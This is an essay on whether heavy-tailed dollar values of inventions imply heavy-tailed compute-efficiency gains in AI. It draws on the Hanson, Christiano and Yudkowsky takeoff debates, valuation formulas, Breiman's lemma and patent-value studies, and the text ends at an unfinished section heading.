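# From the dollar value of inventions to compute-efficiency gains in AI: do heavy tails carry over?

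## What are the two quantities, and who reasons from one to the other?

Economists who study innovation usually measure an invention by the money it earns or saves. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) measure a new training method by how much it reduces the computing power, or compute, a model needs to reach the same performance. A few inventions are worth far more than the rest, and one might infer that a few new methods will likewise supply most of the gain in AI efficiency. Whether that inference is sound affects whether we should expect AI to advance through many small improvements or occasional leaps, and with how much warning.

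### Dollars and compute

An invention has a private value, the money it earns or saves for its owner, and a social value, the benefit it brings to everyone, including users and imitators who pay nothing for it. Suppose a firm that spends $50 million a year on fuel patents a burner that cuts the bill by 2 per cent. The firm saves $1 million a year, so over ten years the burner has a private value of about $10 million, ignoring interest. If competitors with a joint fuel bill of $1 billion later copy the design, they save another $20 million a year, which adds to the burner's social value but not its private value. The burner cuts fuel bills by the same 2 per cent in every factory, so most of the difference in dollars comes from the market size (S), meaning the sales, spending or compute bill to which an improvement applies.

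The efficiency multiplier (m) is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. If the old method takes 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to reach a certain test score and the new one takes 3 × 10²³, then m is 2. Some writers call this the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute, on which better software moves the line to the left. "Software" here includes data as well as algorithms, so it covers both filtering the training text and switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for language, to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

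A compute-efficiency multiplier at fixed performance is hard to interpret without its benchmark, performance level and direction of comparison. In Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the standard example is Hernandez and Brown's measurement of how much compute it took, year by year, to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on one image benchmark. A different benchmark, or a different score on the same benchmark, might give a different answer. Ho reports a case in which the estimated time for required compute to halve varied by a factor of ten depending on the chosen performance threshold. One can also ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match those of 2020, and the two answers may differ.

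Dollar values are added together, while efficiency multipliers are multiplied. A firm with inventions worth $10 million, $20 million and $30 million has $60 million in total. Methods that cut compute by factors of 1.2, 2 and 10 cut it by a factor of 24 together, provided that each keeps its full effect when combined with the others. Forecasters work with the log gain (g), the natural logarithm of the multiplier, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

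| Efficiency multiplier (m) | Log gain (g = ln m) | Share of the total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 72% |
| 24 (all three together) | 3.18 | 100% |

(The parts seem to fall short of 3.18 only because of rounding.) On this scale, a doubling counts for 0.69 whether it comes early or late in a field's history. The scale also compresses large multipliers. A 100x method has ten times the multiplier of a 10x method but only twice its log gain.

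Adding log gains also lets a forecaster put software and hardware on one axis. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain over a stated baseline method. A laboratory that trains with 10²⁴ operations, using methods 24 times as efficient as the baseline, has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁵. If its next model uses ten times the hardware and the same methods, the natural log of effective compute rises by 2.30, the same increase a new 10x method would have produced. Epoch AI warns that this is too simple because it assumes that a better method moves the line sideways without changing its slope. According to the essay, the evidence suggests that software has been cutting the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, with very wide error bars.

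### Heavy tails in numbers

A heavy-tailed quantity has an upper tail that falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large values are not negligible. If the values of inventions instead followed an exponential curve, each additional $10 million, say, would cut the chance of finding a more valuable invention by the same factor, and extremely valuable inventions would be rare enough to ignore.

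In a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x to the power of minus alpha, the tail index. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. With alpha equal to 1, a value ten times as large is ten times as rare; with alpha equal to 2, it is a hundred times as rare. A lognormal quantity has a logarithm that follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. It is also heavy-tailed, though its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. The table below uses invented figures to show how much these distributions differ. The lognormal row has a median of $1 million and a standard deviation of 2 in the logarithm, which puts about two thirds of inventions between $135,000 and $7.4 million.

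| Curve | Over $10 million | Over $100 million | Over $1 billion | Over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average $7.4 million | 1 in 4 | 1 in 750,000 | practically never | practically never |
| Lognormal, median $1 million, average $7.4 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 490,000 |
| Pareto, alpha 2, minimum $1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
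| Pareto, alpha 1, minimum $1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Up to $100 million, the lognormal and the Pareto curve with alpha 1 are hard to tell apart. At $10 billion they differ by a factor of about fifty, but few data sets have more than a handful of cases in that range.

Studies that estimate the dollar value of individual patents and drugs find that the values are highly skewed. The typical patent is worth little, and a small minority account for a large part of the total value.

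In a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest cases do not necessarily make up most of the total. For a Pareto distribution with alpha above 1, the top 1 per cent of cases account for a share of the total equal to 0.01 raised to the power (1 − 1/alpha), which is 10 per cent when alpha is 2 and about 66 per cent when alpha is 1.1. (When alpha is 1 or below, the average is infinite, and in any real sample a few of the largest cases make up much of the sum.) Two people can therefore agree that inventions have heavy-tailed values and still disagree about whether the big ones account for most of the value, and much of the argument about AI has been a disagreement of this kind.

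### Hanson's argument from the innovation literature

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as agriculture and industry did, with each invention helping people build the next. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a single system improves very fast and leaves everyone else behind.

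By 2018 Hanson had narrowed the disagreement to one property, lumpiness. Progress is lumpy if a few large steps make up a large share of it, on a stated measure. In Hanson's view, the main reason to expect one AI system to pull far ahead of the rest is a belief that AI progress comes in unusually few, unusually large packages, so that the team which finds one jumps ahead of its rivals. Against that belief he set the research on innovation in general, which in his reading shows that most of the value lies in many small innovations. He saw the same pattern in computer science and in AI up to that time. He granted that there had been exceptions, nuclear weapons and the origin of humans among them. What he wanted was a reason to think that AI would be another. (In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson keeps this apart from the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how wide a range of jobs a single system has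 to take on in order to be efficient. A field could have one kind of lumpiness without the other.)

Yudkowsky suggested AlphaGo Zero as an example of a lump. The program played Go better than its predecessors without using accumulated human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's estimate of a whole distribution. A single great earthquake does not change what we should expect of earthquakes in general, though two great lumps of AI progress in a row would be stronger evidence. The reply is fair, but it assumes a heavy-tailed distribution. Earthquakes are a textbook example of one, and a giant earthquake is unsurprising only because people already expect one occasionally. A single extreme case would nearly refute an exponential distribution. So Hanson's position already includes a heavy tail, but he denies that the tail holds most of the total.

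Hanson proposed a test using citations. Bigger advances attract more citations, he reasoned, so if progress is lumpier in machine learning than in other fields, citations to machine-learning papers should be lumpier too. A paper published in *Science* that March had found that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, the distributions for most disciplines fall on the same curve, roughly a lognormal. Hanson predicted that recent machine-learning papers would show about the same spread as other fields. He later added that data on the value and citations of patents, compared by topic, might be more direct evidence.

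Days after proposing the test, he noted a way it could fail. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. For example, one field's five advances in a year might have multipliers of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, while another's have 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 50. If the best paper of the year always gets 100 citations, the runner-up 50 and so on, the two fields would have identical citation curves even though the second advanced far more. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and therefore unlikely, and he asked for clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields.

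The worry deserves more weight than he gave it. That nearly every field has the same curve could mean that all fields are equally lumpy, or that citation counts don't reflect how lumpy a field is. The *Science* paper also proposed a mechanism in which the more citations a paper already has, the more likely it is to collect another. This process spreads citations unevenly even among advances of equal merit. A finding that machine-learning citations look ordinary would therefore be weak evidence that machine-learning advances have an ordinary spread of efficiency multipliers.

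Hanson discussed lumpiness again in 2019 in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. He repeats that the lumpiness of citations does not depend on the field, but concedes that lumpiness may still vary "in some more fundamental sense". He describes the distribution as not very lumpy, because the few most-cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of all citations. He also cites the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800 onwards. Progress was not perfectly smooth, he says, but the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He expects this pattern because a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works, and the wait for them spreads its effect over time.

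Of Hanson's evidence, the locomotive record is closest to the forecaster's question, because speed and energy efficiency measure performance. The innovation studies he cites measure value, and citations measure attention. He treats all of these as measures of the same underlying lumpiness. They may be, but that claim needs evidence, and the locomotive record is only one example from one technology.

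Hanson told AI Impacts why the answer matters for timing. Suppose that advanced AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one enormous discovery that could come at any moment, the chance in any given year is about 1 in 200, which is enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on thousands of small steps, the date might shift by 10 per cent either way, so advanced AI would not arrive next year. The two centuries reflect Hanson's view in 2019, and events since then have made timelines that long look less likely, but the argument works for any average date.

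### The argument between Christiano, Yudkowsky and their readers

In late 2021 Yudkowsky resumed the debate, this time with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Christiano based his case for gradual progress on incentives. He argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people try many ways to reach it, and in fields with heavy spending most progress is then gradual by most measures. New approaches do overtake old ones, but they usually start out worse, and in a big field people notice and invest in them before they pull ahead. He found it implausible that more than 30 per cent of progress comes from surprise technologies that leap past their competitors.

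One reader agreed that such leaps are rare, certainly nowhere near 30 per cent of new technologies, but argued that the impact of new technologies is heavy-tailed, so a few that make everything before them obsolete can have an outsized effect. The reader's example was an investor in horses in the late 1800s, who could have repeated Christiano's argument almost word for word and still been ruined by the car. In Christiano's reading of that history, plenty of bad cars came before the good ones. The reader thought this would not have helped the investor much, because the bad cars drew little attention until they suddenly mattered.

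Christiano meant 30 per cent of *progress*, but the reader took him to mean 30 per cent of *technologies*. These can be very different when the distribution has a heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.35, the top 1 per cent of technologies account for 30 per cent of the total. So the reader's point that rare leaps can matter enormously does not contradict Christiano's claim. To contradict it, the reader would have needed to give a figure for how heavy the tail is and say which quantity it describes.

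Another reader came closer to that problem by asking what should be averaged. This reader accepted that narrow fields move in jumps and that averaging over many of them smooths the jumps away. But the Manhattan Project might be a rather small step in a measure that weights all subfields of military technology equally, even though that one subfield had a disproportionately large effect. Since "impactfulness" is heavy-tailed, the reader concluded that the right kind of average would still be quite jumpy. The reader also suspected that a new idea seldom raises the state of the art at once, and instead makes later progress faster. If so, a graph of performance could look smooth at almost every point even though most of the long-run gain came from a few ideas.

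A commenter separately raised algorithms, pointing to changes in kind such as the move from insertion sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, to merge sort, whose running time grows only a little faster than the length. Christiano replied that such leaps are rare at the problem sizes people can run, even in small fields such as combinatorial optimisation, where a fairly good algorithm tends to turn up early and later progress is slow. He guessed that about 10 per cent of "log-space progress" (the sum of the log gains) on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90 per cent from relatively smooth improvement. He added that the share of jumps would fall under a stricter notion of what people care about, and that the size of a "smooth" step depends on how many people are at work. He did not claim deep knowledge of the subject and cited no data set for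 the figure. The commenter conceded that performance moves more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money and labour, but still wondered whether the ideas themselves arrive in jumps.

How much of a field's progress comes from a big jump depends on whether progress is measured on a log scale. Suppose a field improves a millionfold and one big jump supplies 10 per cent of the log gain. The jump is then a factor of about 4, and the small steps multiply to about 250,000. On a plain scale, which counts how many times better than the starting point the field has become, the jump's share also depends on when it happens. If it comes last, it lifts the field from 250,000 to 1,000,000, which is three quarters of the whole improvement. If it comes first, it lifts the field only from 1 to 4, which is a negligible share. Someone who measures impact in units that grow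 with the level of performance could therefore look at Christiano's 90 per cent smooth history and see one leap that mattered more than everything before it, without either of them having the facts wrong.

In one case the participants put a number on the step, and the disagreement shrank. Yudkowsky had argued that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, would flatly contradict Christiano's view if the result was real. He at first took the gain to be 10x to 100x, but an outside estimate, extrapolated from a graph, put it at about 4x. Christiano guessed that the two preceding advances had been worth about 4x and 2x. Holden Karnofsky, who also took part, asked whether the sequence was 4x, 2x, 4x or something more like 4x, 2x, 100x. The last step is 40 per cent of the total log gain in the first sequence and 69 per cent in the second. (These multipliers count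 frames of play, not compute, but the arithmetic is the same.) Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the ordinary speed of software improvement and no challenge to Christiano, but noted that nobody had yet established the true figure.

He kept his larger view, for a reason that shows how much the two quantities can differ. He thought a tenfold gain in efficiency could set off abrupt change, but that a much more likely route was an innovation that takes some necessary step from impossible to merely expensive. His example was a published technique that looks like a 20 per cent improvement but turns out to make a new way of learning possible. The technique has a log gain of 0.18 on the forecaster's scale, the smallest entry in the table of multipliers above. But the step it unlocks has no finite multiplier, because the old method could not have reached that performance with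 any amount of compute.

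## When does a heavy tail survive the conversion from dollars to log gains?

The answer depends on the formula that links an improvement's value in dollars, V, to its efficiency multiplier, m. Reasonable formulas give similar results for small improvements but very different ones for large improvements, which make up the tail.

### Three ways to price a multiplier

Suppose a laboratory spends S = $1 billion a year on compute and adopts a method with multiplier m. If it does the same work as before, it pays S/m and saves S(1 − 1/m), which is the calculation used for the burner that cut a fuel bill by 2 per cent. If it keeps spending $1 billion, it gets work that would have cost m times as much under the old method. The method's value could then be the extra S(m − 1) that the laboratory would otherwise have had to spend on compute. Value could also be defined as proportional to the log gain,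 g, so that every doubling of efficiency is worth the same amount.

| Valuation | Formula | m = 1.1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved at fixed output | S(1 − 1/m) | $91 million | $500 million | $900 million |
| Extra compute otherwise bought | S(m − 1) | $100 million | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Proportional to the log gain | g = ln m | 0.095 units | 0.69 units | 2.30 units |

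If one unit of log gain is worth $1 billion, a 1.1x method is worth between $91 million and $100 million under all three formulas. A 10x method is worth about 10 times as much as a 1.1x method under the saving formula, 24 times under the log formula and 90 times under the extra-compute formula.

These look like unrelated conventions, but they are three cases of one formula. A method with multiplier m acts like a cut in the price of compute from 1 to 1/m. Economists usually measure a buyer's gain from a price cut as the area under the demand curve between the old price and the new one. That area depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. With a constant elasticity, the laboratory buys S × p^(−ε) units at price p, and the area comes to

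V = S × (m^(ε − 1) − 1) / (ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 0, the laboratory buys the same amount at any price, and the expression reduces to the saving formula. At an elasticity of 2, the expression becomes the extra-compute formula. As the elasticity approaches 1, the expression approaches S × ln m, the log formula with each unit of log gain worth S dollars.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, a laboratory spends the same total on compute whatever the price. So a laboratory that holds its budget at $1 billion gains about $2.3 billion from a 10x method. The $9 billion in the table is too high because it values all the extra compute at the old price, at which the laboratory had chosen not to buy it.

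For very large multipliers, what matters is whether the elasticity is below, at or above 1. Below 1, V levels off at a ceiling of S/(1 − ε). At 1, it keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of m. Above 1, it grows like a power of m, with exponent k = ε − 1. (A constant elasticity across a thousandfold fall in price is a strong assumption, and a real demand curve might pass through all three regimes.)

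### The same dollar tail under each formula

Hold the compute bill fixed for now, so that improvements differ only in m. Suppose that V has a Pareto tail with index alpha (α in the formulas), and that V is proportional to a power of the multiplier, V = c × m^k. Then the log gain exceeds some level t exactly when V exceeds c × e^(kt), and so

P(g > t) = P(V > c × e^(kt)), which is proportional to e^(−αkt).

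This is an exponential tail, which Nair, Wierman and Zwart classify as light in their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*. They use the same change of variables to show that the log of any Pareto quantity divided by its minimum is exponential. So under a power formula, a heavy tail in dollars does not carry over to log gains, however small alpha is. Alpha affects only the size of the typical log gain, which averages 1/(αk) if the multipliers start at 1.

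Converting dollar value to log gains greatly reduces concentration. If V is proportional to m and alpha is 1.1, the top 1 per cent of improvements account for about 66 per cent of the dollar value but only 5.6 per cent of the log gain. The log gains follow an exponential distribution that starts at zero, in which the top fraction p accounts for p × (1 − ln p) of the total, whatever the value of alpha.

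Even under an exponential distribution, the top 10 per cent of improvements supply a third of the log gain. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent of log-space progress comes from big jumps, which would fit an exponential distribution if he meant roughly the top 2 per cent of improvements.

A heavy tail does survive under the log formula, V = c × g, which assumes that each doubling of efficiency is worth a fixed dollar amount. Since g exceeds t exactly when V exceeds ct, the two tails have the same shape. If dollar values have a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1.1, log gains do too, and they are as concentrated as the dollars.

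Under the saving formula, V cannot exceed the bill. Any distribution with an upper limit is light-tailed, as *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes. So if the saving formula holds and dollar values have a heavy tail, the tail must come from differences in S rather than from m.

The saving formula also makes large multipliers hard to tell apart. On the $1 billion bill, a 10x method saves $900 million, a 100x method $990 million and a 1,000x method $999 million, so an estimate of V that is wrong by 1 per cent of the bill cannot separate the last two. If savings are spread evenly between zero and the whole bill, the multiplier m exceeds x when the saving exceeds a share 1 − 1/x of the bill, which happens with probability 1/x. The multiplier therefore has a Pareto tail with an index of 1, even though the savings are evenly spread and cannot exceed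 the bill.

A small change in elasticity can change the tail of g, the log gain. If V has a Pareto tail, g has an exponential tail when the elasticity is 1.1 and a Pareto tail when it is 1. These cases are hard to distinguish in practice. On a $1 billion bill, a 10x method is worth $2.59 billion with an elasticity of 1.1 and $2.30 billion with an elasticity of 1, and few estimates of an invention's value are good enough to detect that difference. The two formulas give clearly different values only for enormous multipliers. A millionfold method is worth about $30 billion with the higher elasticity and $14 billion with the lower.

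### How strong a claim is a heavy-tailed log gain?

The claim that log gains are heavy-tailed is far stronger than the claim that multipliers are heavy-tailed. Nair and colleagues prove that a quantity X is heavy-tailed if and only if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. If X is the log gain g of a multiplier m, then e^(sg) equals m^s, so g is heavy-tailed if and only if the average of m^s is infinite for every positive s. Statisticians call the average of m^s the moment of order s, so a heavy-tailed g means that m has no finite moment of any positive order.

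One half of the proof starts from the fact that the cases in which m exceeds x contribute at least x^s × P(m > x) to the average of m^s. If g is heavy-tailed, that product is unbounded as x grows for every positive s, so the average is infinite. In terms of m, g is heavy-tailed when no Pareto curve, of any index, bounds the tail of m from above.

Most heavy-tailed multipliers have light-tailed log gains. For example, a Pareto multiplier with a minimum of 1 and an index of 0.5 has a tail so heavy that its average is infinite. But the average of its fourth root is 2, and because this moment is finite, the log gain is light-tailed.

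The lognormal is a cleaner example. Suppose the multipliers m of new methods follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2, and the logarithm of m has a standard deviation of 1. The average of m is then about 3.3, the average of its square is about 30, and every higher moment is also finite, by a formula that Nair and colleagues give. The multiplier is still heavy-tailed, as every lognormal quantity is, but the log gain g follows a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner than an exponential one.

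The multiplier has a median of 2 under all four distributions in this table. Only the two in which g itself has a Pareto tail have a heavy-tailed log gain.

| Distribution | Over 10x | Over 1,000x | Over 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| m lognormal (g normal) | 1 in 19 | 1 in 4 billion | practically never |
| m Pareto, alpha 1 (g exponential) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| g Pareto, alpha 2 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 800 |
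| g Pareto, alpha 1 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |

The second and last rows give similar odds up to 10x, but at a millionfold they differ by a factor of 25,000. Anyone who proposes a Pareto tail for log gains must either accept odds like those in the bottom two rows or say where the tail stops. Very few distributions in common use behave like this. Nair and colleagues mention the log-Cauchy, whose logarithm has a Pareto-like tail with an index of 1, as one of the few with a heavier tail than the Pareto. They note that some people call it super-heavy-tailed.

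The classification is in one sense too strict. A training run of 6 × 10²³ operations cannot shrink below a single operation, so its multiplier cannot exceed 6 × 10²³ and its log gain cannot exceed 55. Read literally, the definition makes every real multiplier and log gain light-tailed. The labels are still useful for describing a distribution's shape over the range that matters. For example, the claim that log gains follow a Pareto curve up to a multiplier of about 100x and then stop is coherent and has definite consequences. It would be hard to confirm from dollar values, though, because it covers log gains only up to 4.6.

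### When the market varies as well

So far every improvement has applied to the same $1 billion bill, but real inventions apply to markets of very different sizes. An invention's value is then V = S × h(m), where S is the size of the bill and h(m) is the value per dollar of the bill. Depending on the formula, h(m) is 1 − 1/m, ln m or m − 1. V can now have a heavy tail because S has one, h(m) has one, or both do.

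The standard result here is Breiman's lemma, also called Breiman's theorem. According to Denisov and Zwart (2007), in *On a Theorem of Breiman and a Class of Random Difference Equations*, Breiman first stated it in 1965 for indices between 0 and 1; the general version covers every positive index. It has these conditions:

- X and Y are independent, and neither is ever negative.
- The heavier factor, X, is regularly varying with index α. This means that P(X > x) falls like x^(−α), apart from a factor, such as a logarithm, that changes more slowly than any power of x.
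- The lighter factor, Y, has a finite moment of some order above α.

Then, as x grows, the ratio of the two sides of the following approximation tends to 1:

P(XY > x) ≈ E[Y^α] × P(X > x),

where E[Y^α] is the average of Y^α. To see why, fix Y at some value y. The product exceeds x when X exceeds x/y, and for a Pareto-like tail the chance of that is about y^α times the chance that X exceeds x. Averaging over all values of y gives the lemma. The moment condition ensures that very large values of y are too rare to upset the average.

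So the heavier factor sets the tail of V, and the lighter one only multiplies that tail by a constant. This can hide the distribution of m completely. Suppose that markets follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 and a minimum of $10 million, and that the saving formula holds. In one case, every improvement has a multiplier of exactly 2. In another, the multipliers are independent of the market and follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 and a minimum of 1, so one improvement in 100 exceeds 100x. The average of h is one half in both cases, so the chance that an invention is worth more than v is $5 million divided by v, for every v above $10 million. An economist who knew the exact value of every invention worth more than $10 million could not tell from those values which case held.

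With the extra-compute formula, the heavy tail in dollar values can come from the multipliers instead of from S. If S is lognormal, so that all its moments are finite, and m is Pareto with an index of 1, then m − 1 has a heavier tail than S. The dollar values then have a Pareto tail because m does, but the log gain is still exponential.

We can often tell in advance which factor will determine the tail of V. Under the saving formula, h is always below 1, so all its moments are finite and any Pareto tail in S passes to V. Under the log formula, if m has a Pareto tail of any index, g has an exponential tail, so all its moments are finite too. Under both formulas, then, a Pareto tail in market size determines the tail of V, even if the multipliers have a Pareto tail with a smaller index. The two indices need to be compared only when V grows like a power of m, and then the smaller index, after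 allowing for the power, determines the tail of V. Nair and colleagues list the number of copies of books sold among heavy-tailed quantities, so heavy tails in market size are at least not exotic.

*Regularly Varying Functions*, a review by Jessen and Mikosch (2006), reports that if S and h have Pareto-like tails with the same index, their product V also has that index. If both tails are exactly Pareto, the probability that V exceeds x gains a factor proportional to ln x. This makes the tail of V slightly heavier than that of S or h, but a researcher estimating its index would probably not notice.

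Several papers examine how far these conditions can be relaxed. Jessen and Mikosch note that a finite moment of order exactly α for Y is enough if the heavier tail is a constant times x^(−α). Denisov and Zwart built counterexamples showing that this moment and a lighter tail for Y are not enough in general. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) contains a version of the result that, in one case, doesn't require the moment of order α. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) proves a lemma that needs only an upper limit on the heavier tail. If that tail stays below a constant times x^(−α) and the lighter factor has a finite moment of some order above α, the tail of the product also stays below a constant times x^(−α). This lemma may be the most useful in practice, since data on real markets seldom justify more than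 an upper limit.

### What dollar values can still rule out

A forecaster who knows only the distribution of V can still put a limit on h, provided that S and m are independent. Let s be the median market size. At least half of all improvements apply to a market of size s or more, and by independence the same is true of those with h above some level y. Each improvement that meets both conditions is worth more than s × y. Therefore P(V > s × y) is at least half of P(h > y), or

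P(h > y) ≤ 2 × P(V > s × y).

So h cannot have a heavier tail than V, up to a constant. This holds at every y, not only in the limit, and doesn't require Pareto tails or finite moments. For example, if the median market is $100 million and one invention in 1,000 is worth more than $10 billion, then at most one improvement in 500 can have h above 100, which means a multiplier above 101 under the extra-compute formula.

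How much this limits the log gain depends on the valuation. Suppose V has a Pareto tail with index α and the extra-compute formula holds. Then the probability that m exceeds x is below some constant times x^(−α), so m has finite moments of every order below α and g is light-tailed. The same conclusion follows for any elasticity above 1. Under these assumptions, a Pareto tail in the dollar value of inventions rules out heavy-tailed log gains.

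The log formula still limits how heavy the tail of g can be, but less tightly. The tail of g can be as heavy as the tail of V, or any amount lighter. For example, if the median market is $100 million and one invention in 50 is worth more than $230 million, at most one improvement in 25 is a gain of 10x or more.

Under the saving formula the limit is useless, because h never exceeds 1. One could instead try y = 0.99, which corresponds to m = 100. But if the median market is $100 million and, say, one invention in five is worth more than $99 million, the inequality allows up to two improvements in five to exceed 100x, and more data on V would not help much.

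The variance of the logarithms gives another limit, and a handier one for data that look lognormal. (Breiman's lemma does not cover a lognormal heavier factor, because *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* lists the lognormal among the heavy-tailed distributions that are not regularly varying.) If V = S × m^k, then ln V = ln S + k × g, and under independence the variances add:

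variance of ln V = variance of ln S + k² × variance of g.

The lognormal values used earlier for inventions have a standard deviation of 2 in the logarithm, and so a variance of 4. If k is 1 and all markets are the same size, g also has a standard deviation of 2, and a step one standard deviation above the median has 7.4 times the median multiplier. If the logarithm of market size instead has a standard deviation of 1.9, only 0.39 of the variance remains for g, which gives g a standard deviation of 0.62. A step one standard deviation above the median then has 1.9 times the median multiplier. Modest uncertainty about the spread of market sizes therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about the spread of multipliers.

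A Pareto tail in V puts only an upper limit on how heavy the tails of its factors can be. It does not prove that either factor has a Pareto tail. Jessen and Mikosch describe a counterexample, which they attribute to Daren Cline, in which two independent factors are not regularly varying but their product is. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) covers the extra conditions needed to infer a factor's tail from the product's. This inference requires knowing a good deal about the other factor.

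If S and m are correlated, these arguments weaken or fail. Suppose the largest multipliers occur on narrow problems with little spending. In the extreme case, market size is $10 million divided by h. Every improvement is then worth $10 million, however heavy the tail of h, and a forecaster who assumed independence would conclude from the dollar values that no large multipliers exist.

A positive correlation causes the opposite error, because it can make the tail of V heavier than that of either factor. If S is proportional to h and both have a Pareto tail with an index of 2, V is proportional to the square of h and has an index of 1. The mean dollar value is then infinite, although S and h each have a finite mean. The inequality still holds, because improvements with a large h apply to large markets more often than they would under independence, but we can no longer use Breiman's lemma to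 identify the source of the tail. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to certain kinds of dependence, but using it requires knowing how S and m depend on each other. In AI, a method's multiplier can change with the amount of compute it is applied to, so independence is doubtful.

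## How much of the tail in dollar value comes from the size of the market?

The heavy tail in dollar values could come mainly from market size or from the value an invention adds per dollar of its market, and only data can show which. Economists have estimated the value of inventions by surveying inventors, adding up royalties and drug profits, and tracking share prices. They disagree about the shape of the extreme tail, but all of their estimates rise with market size.

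### How heavy are the measured tails?

F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight data sets on inventions, including German patents and new drugs, in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000). In each set, the most valuable tenth of the inventions earned between 48 and 93 per cent of the total. In a Pareto distribution, the top tenth has 48 per cent of the total when alpha is about 1.47 and 93 per cent when alpha is about 1.03.

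Drugs may have an even heavier tail. Grabowski and Vernon estimated the present value of each new drug and sorted the drugs into tenths by value. From their figures, Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, inferred a tail index of about 2/3. With that index, a value ten times as large is only 4.6 times as rare, and the average is infinite. In a large sample from an exact Pareto curve with this index, the total is on average three times the largest single value. But the estimate is rough because it rests on ten groups of drugs, and it shows little about the handful at the very top. Sornette also describes a 1998 study by Scherer of university patent royalties, drug profits and the stock-market returns of high-technology start-ups. Those tails were also compatible with an index below 1, although the curve bent noticeably towards the low end.

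*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) compared the tails of monetary value and patent citations. The monetary data were patent owners' own valuations in the Netherlands and the UK and a small set of Harvard licence revenues. The citation data came from the European and US patent offices and a narrow set of patents on CT scanners. For most of these data, the paper used the Hill estimator, which infers the tail index from how far the largest observations exceed a cut-off. The index was about 0.6 to 1 for monetary value and 3 to 5 for citations. Two of the three monetary data sets consist of owners' guesses, and errors in those guesses may have stretched the tail somewhat, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

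Sornette reports that Harhoff and Scherer, by contrast, found that a lognormal best fitted a sample of roughly 800 high-value patents, and strongly rejected a power law for the sample as a whole. Silverberg and Verspagen accept that their distributions look lognormal overall and argue only that the extreme tail is fatter. Sanditov (2005), in *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, traces part of the disagreement to where each side starts the tail. An earlier German study by Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel started it at 23,000 Deutschmarks, a low bar for a valuable patent. The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto curve matters mainly for the average value of an invention, which is finite under a lognormal but infinite under a Pareto curve with an index of 0.6 to 1.

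Other methods measure the bulk of the distribution better than its tail. A European survey asked the inventors of 7,752 patents for the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day it was granted. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017), which uses the survey to check its own estimates, reports that about 68 per cent of the answers were below €1 million. That figure does not show whether the best patents were worth €10 million or €10 billion.

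Patent renewals have a similar limit. Owners pay fees to keep a patent in force, and an owner who keeps paying presumably earns more from the patent than the fee. Danish, Ranjan and Sharma (2022) used this reasoning to value 555 Indian patents in *Valuation of patents in emerging economies*. The highest Indian fee in their schedule is about $550, so a patent that earns $1,000 in its last year looks the same as one that earns $1 billion. Above that fee, the shape of the distribution comes from the lognormal curve they assumed. They also left out the 26 per cent of patents that were still in force, which probably included some of the best.

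Market size affects each of these figures differently. A royalty is usually a percentage of the licensee's sales. A drug's present value depends on how many patients take it and what they pay. An inventor who names a selling price is guessing what a buyer could earn. Danish and colleagues predict value partly from the number of countries where the owner sought protection, and each additional country is another market.

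In one case, market size accounts for nearly all of the spread in dollar value. Sornette and Zajdenweber had no good data on the distribution of returns to research, so in *Economic returns of research* they used the cinema revenues of successful films as a stand-in and found a tail index of about 1.5. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took in more than $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place. Cinema tickets cost roughly the same whatever is showing, so that factor of forty is mostly a difference in the number of tickets sold, and the index of 1.5 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much discoveries vary.

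### A patent's value as a share of the firm

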